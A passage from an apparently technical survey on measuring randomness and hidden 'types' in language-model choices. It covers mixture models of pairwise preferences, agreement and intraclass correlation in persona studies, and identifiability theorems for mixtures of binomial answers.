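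If the two probabilities on the right are 0.7 and 0.8 and the one on the left is 0.6, the shortfall is 0.2. Chawla and colleagues averaged such shortfalls over triples of items. They then fitted a curve on which an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows. They simulated 1,000 data sets from that curve to see how large a shortfall sampling error alone would produce.

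The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They remained so when the test used only one prompt wording and one order at a time, which rules out a simple preference for the first option as the cause. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The typical excess over the simulated shortfall varied greatly. It was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The fitted curve is an approximation that is most accurate when the items' scores are close together, so the claim to have excluded every model of this kind is slightly too strong.

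To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry mixture in which each component also has a probability αₖ of tossing a fair coin:

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))].

Here πₖ is the share of component k and θᵢₖ is its score for item i. With αₖ = 0.2 and a score gap of 2, a component picks the higher-scoring item with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.80. The fit allowed up to five components, with a prior that favored fewer. Chawla and colleagues summarize each fit by its effective number of components, which is e raised to the entropy of the shares. Two equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

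| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

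An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation did not converge well.

Some components have a plausible meaning. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4's answers had a single component, which favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Human participants' answers split into three components. The largest (59 percent) resembled Gemma 4's, while another (26 percent) favored saving doctors and executives instead. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1's main component ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st, while two others with a combined share of 41 percent ranked it third. Chawla and colleagues interpret the moral components as competing values and the factual ones as persistent confusion about particular items.

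Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the mixture predicts comparisons left out of the fit. They divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this for each group. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with or without the coin tosses. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent on jokes and city populations. The researchers attribute the small gains to fits with close to one component, but their estimates of the number of components for those two tasks go as high as 3.49 and 4.86. In those cases, the extra components may reflect little of how the language model chooses.

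Another check used synthetic data generated from the mixture model, varying the number of components, the noise level and the similarity between components. Chawla and colleagues report good recovery for up to four components and worse recovery for five, although the sweep they describe used one, two, three and five components and did not include four. Recovery also failed when coin tosses dominated or when many components had similar scores. Four of the estimates in the table are above 4, where recovery is less reliable.

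These results are good evidence against one ordering with identical, independent noise on every item. They are much weaker evidence for several orderings, because each comparison came from a separate context. Chawla and colleagues fit the mixture with a likelihood that depends only on how often each item beat each other item. Their model draws a new component for every comparison, so it doesn't assume that a run keeps the same ordering. A single chooser with the same choice probabilities as the mixture would have the same likelihood, even if its own preferences were circular.

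Single choices can't always distinguish a mix of hidden types from one random chooser. If equal shares of runs have the rankings A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. A single chooser that tosses a biased coin for each pair can produce the same probabilities. If one run answered all three comparisons, independently given its type, a type with an exact ranking would never produce a cycle, but the coin-tossing chooser would produce one a third of the time (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). Several comparisons drawn from one prefix could therefore distinguish the two.

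A single chooser can also violate strong stochastic transitivity without circular preferences. Suppose a model is certain that city X has a score of 1 and city Y a score of 0.5, but its score for an unfamiliar city Z is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. It always puts X above Y, and it puts Y above Z 54 percent of the time and X above Z 58 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to put X above Z 100 percent of the time. Uneven knowledge like this seems a natural explanation for some errors on the factual tasks, but it can't explain a true cycle such as the one in GPT-OSS's moral choices.

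The mixture model doesn't explain all of the violations either. OLMo 3 had one of the largest excess shortfalls on half-lives, 0.077, but the fit found only one component there. A single component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something other than the fitted component must have produced those violations. The same is true of several other cases with smaller excesses, including Gemma 3 on three of the four tasks.

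Chawla and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say their method can't separate several components from noise that is correlated across items, and that no evidence outside the choice data has yet confirmed the components. They suggest that analyzing the models' written reasoning or internal activations could confirm them.

Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" only for models with independent, identically distributed noise, which can mislead readers who know the older literature. In Block and Marschak's sense, the term covers any joint distribution of scores and therefore any mixture of rankings, including the one Chawla and colleagues propose. Pair data would rule out random utility in this older sense only if they violated a condition such as the triangle inequality.

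### Separating preferences from errors

Researchers can also use assumptions to divide up the randomness of a single type. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) jointly estimate what a model values and how reliably it acts on those values. They had three language models play three games about shared resources, with 24 personas and a control condition with no persona. In each round, the model chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute. The choices affected its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two and an environmental outcome.

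For a one-shot choice, their model reduces to

P(a) = (1 − ε) e^(βq(a)) / Σ e^(βq(a′)) + ε/m,

where q(a) is the value of action a under the estimated preferences, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and m is their number. The precision β measures how closely choices follow those values. The lapse rate ε is the probability of a purely random choice, like the coin tosses in the mixture of Chawla and colleagues. For the games, Abels and colleagues add parameters for short-sighted planning, for discounting of later rounds and for a tendency to repeat the previous action.

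The data alone can't determine the scale of the preferences, because doubling all the weights on payoffs and the environment while halving β leaves every probability the same. Abels and colleagues therefore make the sizes of the main preference weights sum to one.

Varying the stakes can separate precision from lapses, but only under the further assumption that the precision and the lapse rate stay the same across scenarios. Suppose a model picks the better of two options 80 percent of the time. It might never lapse and have a βq gap of 1.39, or it might always recognize the better option but choose at random 40 percent of the time. Both explanations fit the choices in that one scenario. If the gap in value doubles, the first explanation predicts 94 percent and the second still predicts 80.

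Abels and colleagues collected choices in 500 scenarios per game, repeating 100 of them ten times and presenting the rest once. The joint model predicted choices in held-out scenarios better than versions that fixed preferences to those described in the persona prompt or assumed nearly perfect choice. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in another. Without a persona, however, preferences estimated from standard one-shot questionnaires gave far more weight to the partner's payoff than those estimated from the games. These tests support using the model for prediction, but Abels and colleagues caution that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making. Their priors also favor precise choices with few lapses, which affects the estimated separation where the data don't determine it.

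Their method treats all runs of a model with the same persona as having the same preferences. Suppose that, in a set of one-shot choices between a selfish and a generous option, half of the runs always chose the selfish one and half always chose the generous one. The pooled share of generous choices would be one half at all stakes, and the formula would fit perfectly with a lapse rate of one. The formula would therefore describe a mix of two deterministic types as a single chooser acting at random.

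## Two choices per context: agreement and correlation

Suppose that a run answers the same two-option question twice, and that the two answers are independent once we fix the run's type. A type that answers A with probability p then gives A both times with probability p². If E stands for the average across types and μ for the overall probability of A, the pair probabilities are

P(AA) = E[p²]

P(AB) = P(BA) = μ − E[p²]

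P(BB) = 1 − 2μ + E[p²].

Single choices already give μ, so the second choice adds only one new number, E[p²]. But this is the number we were missing, because the variance of p across types is E[p²] − μ², and therefore

Var(p) = P(AA) − P(A)².

Pairs thus give the variance between types, and subtracting it from the total variance, μ(1 − μ), leaves the variance within them.

We can estimate E[p²] by coding A as 1 and B as 0 and multiplying the two answers in each pair. The product is 1 only when both answers are A, so its average over many pairs approaches E[p²]. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to check whether classifiers' estimates of their own uncertainty are correct.

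For a language model without a persona in its prompt, the two answers must share some sampled text. The model described earlier opens with one of two arguments, then answers A with probability 0.7 in 60 percent of runs and 0.2 in the rest. If we save the text once the argument is written and draw one answer from each of two copies, both answers are A with probability 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.31, so the variance of p is 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06. If we draw the two answers from two fresh contexts, each context samples its own argument, and both answers are A with probability 0.25. The estimated variance is then zero, whatever types the model has.

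The formula also assumes that the two answers are independent given the type. If the first answer is in context when the model gives the second, the model may repeat it, and we would mistake the repetition for a difference between types. A tendency to alternate is easier to notice because it would make P(AA) smaller than P(A)². A variance can't be negative, so no mixture of types with independent answers fits such data.

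### From variance to agreement

The intraclass correlation is the variance of the choice probabilities across types divided by the total variance of the choice:

ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ)).

ρ equals the ordinary correlation between the two answers in a pair, because their covariance is E[p²] − μ², or Var(p), and each answer has variance μ(1 − μ). If all types share the same p, ρ is 0. If every type is deterministic, p² equals p for each type, so E[p²] = μ and ρ is 1.

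We can turn ρ into a rate of agreement. The answers differ with probability 2(μ − E[p²]), which equals 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), so

P(agree) = 1 − 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

When the model splits evenly between A and B, the probability of agreement is 0.5 + 0.5ρ. The table applies this formula to six mixtures, all with P(A) = 1/2.

| Probability of A within each type (shares) | P(AA) | P(one of each) | P(BB) | ρ | Agreement |
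|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (equal) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 (a single type) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 (equal) | 0.3125 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (equal) | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 1, 1/2 and 0 (equal) | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 1 and 1/3 (1/4 and 3/4) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Pairs separate all six, but only through the mean and variance of p, so two mixtures that share both still look the same.

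Pairs help because the first answer is evidence about the run's type. Suppose half the runs answer A with probability 0.75 and half with probability 0.25. A run that has just answered A is of the 0.75 type with probability 3/4, so the chance that its next answer is also A is 3/4 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 0.25 = 0.625, up from 0.5. If every run instead chooses by a fair coin flip, that chance stays at 0.5.

Agreement is harder to interpret when the split is uneven. A single type that answers A with probability 0.9 gives the same answer twice 82 percent of the time, as often as the equal mix of types at 0.9 and 0.1. But ρ is 0 for the single type and 0.64 for the mix, so an agreement rate means little unless we also know the share of A.

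The same reasoning works for more than two options. The three earlier mixtures all gave shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but they differ in how often two choices from the same type agree. The choices agree 38 percent of the time for the single random type, always for the three deterministic types, and 76 percent of the time for the even mix of one fixed and one random type.

### Letting a predictor see one of two answers

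Machine learning researchers have used the same idea to separate a predictor's aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from its lack of knowledge. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a predictor that gives a coin a 50 percent chance of heads. The predictor may have correctly identified a fair coin, or it may be unable to tell apart two kinds of coins with opposite biases.

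Both predictors can be calibrated in the usual sense, which requires that half of the coins they give a 50 percent chance of heads come up heads. Johnson and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, second-order calibration, which also requires a predictor to correctly report how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it can't distinguish. This variance is zero for the fair coin and positive for the biased coins.

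A single flip of each coin isn't enough to check the reported variance, so the predictor is trained on pairs of independent outcomes for each case and can use one outcome when predicting the other. Seeing the other outcome doesn't improve the prediction if the coin is already known to be fair, but it does if the coin comes from an unknown mix, because the outcome is evidence about which coin was flipped.

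Their main theorem makes this exact. If a predictor is calibrated on pairs, then its probability for one outcome, together with the covariance it assigns to the two, is second-order calibrated. The converse also holds, and each second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. The reason is the algebra we have just used: a calibrated pair prediction is the average product of the true probabilities within a group of indistinguishable cases, and subtracting the product of the averages leaves their covariance. For a single outcome y, the variance is

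V(y) = P(y) × [P(y after seeing y) − P(y)].

If half the coins land heads with probability 0.75 and half with probability 0.25, the predicted chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.625 after one head, and V = 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. If half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, the predicted chance rises to 1, and V = 0.25.

Johnson and colleagues also use the variance to limit how far most coins can be from the average. If the predictor is calibrated and the variance is at most v, at least 95 percent of coins have a probability of heads within √(v/0.05) of one half. A variance of 0.0005 therefore puts at least 95 percent of coins within 0.1 of one half, and with a mean of one half it corresponds to an intraclass correlation of only 0.002. At a variance of 0.0625, the limit is greater than 1, so it excludes nothing. For a language model that splits evenly between two choices, a correlation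 very close to zero would be good evidence that nearly every run is close to a coin toss, but a moderate correlation would not determine the shape of the mixture.

They tested the method in 2024 on small networks trained for the purpose. One test used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by more than 50 people. The network learned from two randomly chosen labels per photograph and had to estimate how far its predictions were from the true shares of labels. Its average variance estimate was 0.054, close to the actual squared error of 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, which measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, estimated 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by adding categories and scrambling the middle of each picture. The ensemble's error rose to 0.148, but its estimate stayed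 at 0.014. The estimate from pairs rose to 0.153, close to the actual error of 0.150.

In another test, a 19-million-parameter language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often in its training data. Johnson and colleagues scored each statement by dividing its probability before cheating by its probability after. For a calibrated model, one minus this score is an upper limit on the average chance that the statement is false. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the statement that the digit was six scored 0.25, and the statement that it was even scored 0.53. The error rate was mostly slightly below the limit, but some scores were above 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model.

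The last test was a game in which the player can take a shortcut across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. An 85-million-parameter model imitated pairs of paths by experts who knew where the patch was, although the model could see it only half the time. Since both paths in a pair avoided the same patch, the model could learn how much knowing one path helped predict the other. When the model couldn't see the patch, the scoring rule rejected paths across the lake and kept those around it. These experiments show that the theory can work in practice, but Johnson and colleagues left large language models to future work.

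Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method from pairs to any number of answers per case. In their example, a model predicts a 50 percent chance that the bone in an X-ray needs a cast. If the scans that get this prediction are all ambiguous, two doctors who judge each scan independently will produce the four possible pairs of answers equally often. If half of the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, the doctors will always agree. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that some data never come in pairs, such as a health outcome that happens only once to each patient. With a language model, anyone who has saved the text of a run can return to it for another answer.

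In these examples, the types are properties of coins or images, and the network is the predictor. When we study a language model's own choices, the run replaces the coin and the analyst replaces the network. If the analyst already knows the overall share of each answer, seeing one answer from a run helps them predict another from the same run only if runs differ.

### Repeated calls with a persona in the prompt

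Several studies from 2026 put a persona in the prompt and ask the model the same question more than once. The persona identifies the type, so the researchers know which answers belong together even if each comes from a fresh context. The separate calls are also independent given the prompt, as the formulas require. Many of the answers are on a scale rather than a choice between two options, but the intraclass correlation still measures the share of the variance that lies between personas.

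Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 of their survey-based personas, each with 31 attributes. They asked it 15 questions about each persona three times, in separate calls, for a total of 45,000 answers. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.825, which leaves 17.5 percent of the variance within personas. Two answers to the same question from the same persona were identical 70.5 percent of the time, and all three were identical 57.9 percent of the time.

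Their results also show that agreement and correlation can diverge. Interest in politics had the highest agreement of the 15 questions, at 92.1 percent, but the lowest correlation, at 0.645. In the main part of the study, the model had answered "Quite interested" for 88.6 percent of personas, so most repeated answers would have matched even if the persona made no difference. For religiosity, the repeated answers were identical only 51.9 percent of the time, but the correlation was 0.930, because on a scale from 0 to 10 a persona's repeated answers could differ by a point or so and still be far from those of other personas.

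The earlier 12 percent figure is the ratio of this within-persona variance, which averaged 0.098 in units of the variance of human answers, to an unexplained human variance of 0.808. Suchecki and Florès had only one answer per question from each human respondent, so the 0.808 combines lasting differences between people with any randomness in their answers. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5-mini is about eight times as consistent as a person.

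*The Chameleon's Limit* covers eight models and 1,144 personas, each described by 26 attributes. The models introduced themselves as each persona three times at a temperature of 0.9. The study estimates the correlation for seven features of the text, such as its length and how often it uses first-person pronouns, with the standard formula

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) MSW).

Here k is the number of texts per persona, MSW is the average variance among texts by the same persona, and MSB is k times the variance of the persona averages. If personas made no difference, MSB and MSW would be about equal and the estimate would be near zero. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, had the lowest mean estimate over the seven features, at 0.166, and Qwen3-4B had the highest, at 0.505. A high value does not necessarily mean that a model portrays its personas richly. Qwen3-4B also relied the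 most on a template, with the least varied opening sentences of the eight models.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *Stable Personas*. They gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1, personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, each described in three wordings. They ran every combination 50 times and also ran the models without a persona, for 3,473 conversations in all. In each one, the model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in the scores. Model and wording together accounted for less than 1 percent, and 6.8 percent remained.

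The 92.3 percent is high partly because of the choice of personas. The average score was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one, and other sources of variation are small compared with these gaps. By a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, the persona accounts for about 94 percent of the variance across these three conditions, but only about 71 percent without the low persona. The remaining 6.8 percent includes both randomness between runs and differences between models that vary by persona, because the statistical analysis gives each model only a single shift that applies to all personas. The moderate persona, for example, averaged 15.7 with Claude and 22.1 with GPT OSS.

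*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) offers a more direct comparison with people. One of its three surveys asked Americans 14 policy questions and asked most of them again ten days later. Bang and colleagues didn't need a second call for the simulated respondents, because they read the probability of each answer option from the model. From these probabilities they calculated the share of the variance that lies between personas, which is what repeated calls would show on average. They could do this because they kept each persona's probabilities separate, whereas averaging them would have given only μ.

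With Qwen3.8-27B, seven common ways of building personas reached 33 to 59 percent of the human test-retest correlation. Their simulated respondents crossed the scale's midpoint in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of repeated answers, compared with 8.1 percent for real respondents. The new method adds fixed traits to each persona, such as how closely the person follows politics and on which issues they disagree with their party. It reached 95 percent of the human correlation, and its simulated respondents crossed the midpoint in 7.4 percent of repeated answers.

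However, the method also sharpens the answer probabilities, using the same formula as a temperature of 0.15. A 60/40 split between two options becomes about 94/6. Without this step, reliability falls from 95 to 54 percent of the human level. The high figure therefore results largely from how the researchers processed the output, and is weak evidence of how consistent the model is at its ordinary settings. With another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the same settings made the simulated respondents more stable than people, and they switched sides in only 0.4 percent of cases. When Bang and colleagues repeated the test with reworded questions, the new personas reached 90 percent of the human level with Qwen, so their stability didn't depend entirely on seeing the identical prompt. None of the other personas exceeded 86 percent.

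### What the persona studies identify

These correlations compare the variation between labelled prompts with the variation within them. They measure how strongly a set of personas steers a model's answers, and they depend on which personas the researchers chose and how they sampled or processed the answers. They do not show what produces the variation within a prompt, because each call with the same persona is a single-shot sample from that prompt. The 17.5 percent of variance that Suchecki and Florès found within personas could come from coin tosses, from hidden types that differ between runs of the same persona, or from both.

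A high correlation between personas also doesn't show that a model without a persona is a mixture of them. Two models could both follow every persona prompt perfectly but behave differently without one. One picks a character at the start of each run and keeps it, while the other tosses a coin for each answer. Both would have an intraclass correlation of 1 in a study of prompted personas. To tell them apart, we would need two answers that share sampled text and were given without a persona prompt.

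Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues come closer to this in a second experiment, where models filled in the questionnaire three times during one conversation. Lasting differences between conversations accounted for 5.5 percent of the variance, and 2.6 percent remained. This could mean that runs with the same persona settle at different levels. But the 5.5 percent may again include differences in how particular models play particular personas, and answers within one conversation can influence each other.

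In their runs without a persona, the questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2, over about 50 runs each. The score is the sum of 12 items worth up to 3 points each. If the answers were independent and had the same probabilities in every run, each item's variance could be at most 2.25. The standard deviation of the total could then be at most √(12 × 2.25), or about 5.2, and only if every item split evenly between the lowest and highest answers. DeepSeek's scores varied more than this, so its answers within a run were very probably correlated. Hidden types would produce this pattern, but so would a model that matches each answer to its earlier ones.

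## Three or more choices per context: the identifiability theorems

Pairs of choices can't distinguish two mixtures with the same mean and variance of the choice probability p, but further choices from the same run can. How many choices we need depends on the number of types, the number of options per question, and whether the model answers one question repeatedly or several different questions in the run.

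### What each further choice adds

Suppose again that a run's answers are independent once we fix its type. The probability that its first j answers are all A is then the average of pʲ across types, which is the j-th moment of the mixing distribution. Three choices therefore give the first three moments as P(A), P(AA) and P(AAA). They give nothing more, because all the other probabilities follow from these three. For example,

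P(AAB) = P(AA) − P(AAA)

P(ABB) = P(A) − 2P(AA) + P(AAA).

In the same way, n choices give only the first n moments. To estimate the j-th moment, Tian and colleagues take every group of j answers within a run, calculate the share of groups that are all A, and average that share over runs. A run with the answers A, A and B contains three pairs, one of which is AA, so it counts as 1/3 toward the second moment and 0 toward the third.

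Three populations show what the extra moments can do.

| Population | P(A) | P(AA) | P(AAA) | P(AAAA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.75, half at 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| 20% at 1, 80% at 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| 12.5% at 1, 12.5% at 0, 75% at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.219 | 0.172 |

Triples can separate the first two populations, which no number of pairs can do. The populations differ most clearly in the share of runs with exactly two A's out of three, which is 28 percent in the first and 21 percent in the second. With 400 runs, the standard error of that share is about two percentage points.

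The first and third populations also have the same distribution of triples. Every run in the first leans one way without being certain, while every run in the third is either completely fixed or a fair coin. The earth mover's distance between the two populations is 0.25, so any estimate based on three choices per run must be at least 0.125 away from one of them. A fourth choice separates them, because two A's and two B's appear in 21 percent of runs from the first population and 28 percent from the third.

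### Solving for two types

If we know that there are only two types, we can calculate them from three choices. Let the higher type lie a distance x above the mean μ and the lower type a distance y below it. The share of the higher type must be y/(x + y) for the mean to come out right, and a little algebra gives

V = xy

S = V(x − y),

where V is the variance of p and S is the average of (p − μ)³. In terms of the data, S = P(AAA) − 3P(A)P(AA) + 2P(A)³.

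Pairs of choices determine only the product xy. In the first two populations this is 0.0625, which fits x = y = 0.25, x = 0.5 with y = 0.125, and any other x between 0.125 and 0.5 with a matching y. *Mixtures of Experts Models* calls such a set of equally good solutions a "non-identifiability set". The third choice also determines the difference x − y, which equals S/V. This is 0 in the first population and 0.0234/0.0625 = 0.375 in the second. Together, the product and the difference leave one solution in each case.

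The number of A's among n independent answers with the same p follows a binomial distribution, so statisticians call this problem a mixture of binomials. Blischke (1962), in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*, constructed moment estimators for two types and showed that they approach the best attainable precision as the number of choices per chooser grows. With r types, there are 2r − 1 unknowns (r probabilities and r − 1 free shares), while n choices supply n equations. In general we therefore need at least 2r − 1 choices, and *Mixtures of Experts Models* credits Teicher with proving that this number is enough. Teicher's later paper, *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (1963), points out that binomial mixtures are not identifiable in general and treats the finite case separately. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement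 Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, credit the result for two types and three choices to both Teicher and Blischke.

### Three different questions: Kruskal's theorem

An experimenter can also ask the same run three different questions. Allman and colleagues analyze this case using a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Each question has a table in which each row lists one type's probability of giving each answer. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This is stricter than ordinary rank, which requires only one such set. If two types answer a question identically, that question's table has a Kruskal rank of 1, however much the other types differ.

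Suppose there are r types, all with positive shares, and the three tables have Kruskal ranks I₁, I₂ and I₃. If

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

then the distribution of the three answers determines every share and every answer probability, up to the order of the types.

With two types and three binary questions, each table has the rows (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b), which are linearly independent whenever a and b differ. If the types differ on all three questions, the ranks add up to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which meets the theorem's requirement of 2 × 2 + 2. If the types have the same answer probabilities on one question, the sum falls to 5, and only two questions carry information about the type.

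Two questions are not enough to identify the types, even with infinitely many runs. Suppose that AA and BB each have a probability of 0.3125, and AB and BA each have a probability of 0.1875. Two equally common types could produce these probabilities if one answers A to each question with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. They could also do so if one type always answers A to the first question, the other always answers B, and they answer A to the second with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, respectively. So each type's answer to the first question could be quite random or completely fixed. A model with two types has five unknowns here, one share and four answer probabilities, but the table of answer pairs has only three free numbers. Finding the types amounts to factoring a matrix, and a matrix usually has many factorizations.

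A third question rules out most of these factorizations. Among runs where the model answers A to it, the shares of the types change, but each type still answers the first two questions with the same probabilities. The same types must therefore fit two different tables, one for each answer to the third question.

### More types and more questions

Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to more questions by combining them into three groups. Two binary questions together act as one question with four possible answers, and three act as one with eight. For almost all parameter values, the Kruskal rank of a group equals the number of types or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. For example, five binary questions can be split into groups of two, two and one. With four types, these groups have ranks of 4, 4 and 2, which add up to 10 and again just meet the condition.

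In general, a mixture of r types is generically identifiable from

2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

different binary questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is a modest requirement, since 16 types need only nine questions. The result still holds if the analyst fixes the shares in advance, for example by assuming that all types are equally common.

Counting unknowns can't show that a model's parameters are identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite Goodman's example of a model with three types and four binary questions. It has 14 unknowns and the answers have 15 free probabilities, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit the same data. The theorem's formula requires five questions for three types.

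The word "generically" matters more for personas than for many other applications. Two personas may disagree about politics but give the same answers to most other questions, and a questionnaire on which many types coincide can be one of the exceptions. Deterministic types can also fail the condition. With four such types and five questions, at least two types must give the same answer to the fifth question, so its rank is 1 and the sum is at most 9. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and deterministic types can still be identified if any two of them differ on at least two questions. Each type then always gives its own pattern of answers, and no random type could produce those patterns without also producing others in between.

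### Repeating one question

The generic result doesn't carry over to repeats of a single question, because repetition makes all three tables the same. Such parameter values form a set of measure zero, so they could all be exceptions. Repeats also carry less information. Three different binary questions have eight possible answer patterns, but with three repeats only the number of A's matters, and it has four possible values.

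Vandermeulen and Scott prove that 2r − 1 choices identify any mixture of r types among all mixtures with at most r types. Their result covers any kind of data and makes no assumptions about the types. They also show that fewer choices aren't enough without such assumptions. For a binary question, the same number follows from Kruskal's condition if we split the repeats into groups of r − 1, r − 1 and 1. The groups then have ranks r, r and 2, which add up to the required 2r + 2.

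Vandermeulen and Scott show that with one more choice, 2r in total, no other mixture fits, however many types it has. They call such a mixture "determined" and use "identifiable" for the weaker property that no other mixture with the same number of types or fewer fits.

| Number of types | Repeats needed to identify them among mixtures with no more types | Repeats needed to exclude all other mixtures | Different binary questions that suffice generically |
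|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 16 | 7 |
| 16 | 31 | 32 | 9 |

The first and third populations above show how the second and third columns differ. Three choices identify the types at 0.75 and 0.25 if we know that there are at most two types. Without that knowledge, we can't rule out the third population, which has three types and fits equally well.

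For binary questions, a short argument shows why the fourth choice excludes every alternative. Consider the average across types of

(p − 0.25)²(p − 0.75)².

This polynomial has degree four, so four choices per run are enough to calculate its average. It is zero at 0.25 and 0.75 and positive everywhere else, and its average over the first population is zero. Any mixture with the same four moments must therefore have all its types at those two points, and the mean then fixes their shares. This also rules out continuous mixing distributions. In the third population the average is 0.0117, which equals the gap between the two values of P(AAAA).

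### Types that fewer choices can determine

Two choices per context are enough to identify either of the explanations we started with. A fair coin is a single type, so the probability of choosing A has a mean of one half and no variance across runs, which is possible only if every run has p = 1/2. Two deterministic types never produce one A and one B in the same context, so P(AB) is zero. Since P(AB) is the average of p(1 − p), it is zero only if every type has p = 0 or p = 1.

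Similar polynomials show that, for a binary question, determining a population takes one choice per context for each deterministic type and two for every other type. The second population, with one type at 1 and one at 0.375, therefore needs three choices, and the third, with two deterministic types and a coin, needs four. But these results assume that the probabilities are known exactly. Types at 0.99 and 0.01 in equal shares produce almost exactly the same pairs of choices as a population in which 48 percent of runs always answer A, 48 percent always answer B and 4 percent toss a fair coin.

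Vandermeulen and Scott derive the result for deterministic types from a more general property, joint irreducibility. A set of types is jointly irreducible if a weighted sum of their answer distributions is never a valid distribution when any weight is negative. They prove that two choices per context determine any mixture of such types. Two deterministic types have the distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a sum with weights c and d is (c, d), which can't be a distribution if c or d is negative. Types at 0.75 and 0.25 are not jointly irreducible, because 1.2 times the first minus 0.2 times the second gives (0.85, 0.15), a valid distribution. On a binary question, the two deterministic types are the only jointly irreducible pair.

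With more options, more types can be identified. Types can be identified if each one sometimes gives an answer that no other type ever gives. In the earlier three-option example, one type always chose the first option and the other split its choices between the remaining two. This example meets the condition, so two choices per run would determine both types and their shares.

A weaker property is linear independence, which means that no type's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. Vandermeulen and Scott show that three choices then identify the types and four exclude all alternatives, however many types there are. This doesn't help with binary questions, where each distribution has only two entries and so at most two distributions can be linearly independent. For example, a fair coin's distribution, (0.5, 0.5), is half of (1, 0) plus half of (0, 1). Two types need three and four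 choices for these results even without assuming linear independence.

Extra options are therefore useful once there are repeats, although they make no difference with single choices. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, measure the gain. If every set of q types is linearly independent, n choices identify r types as long as

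2r − 1 ≤ (q − 1)n.

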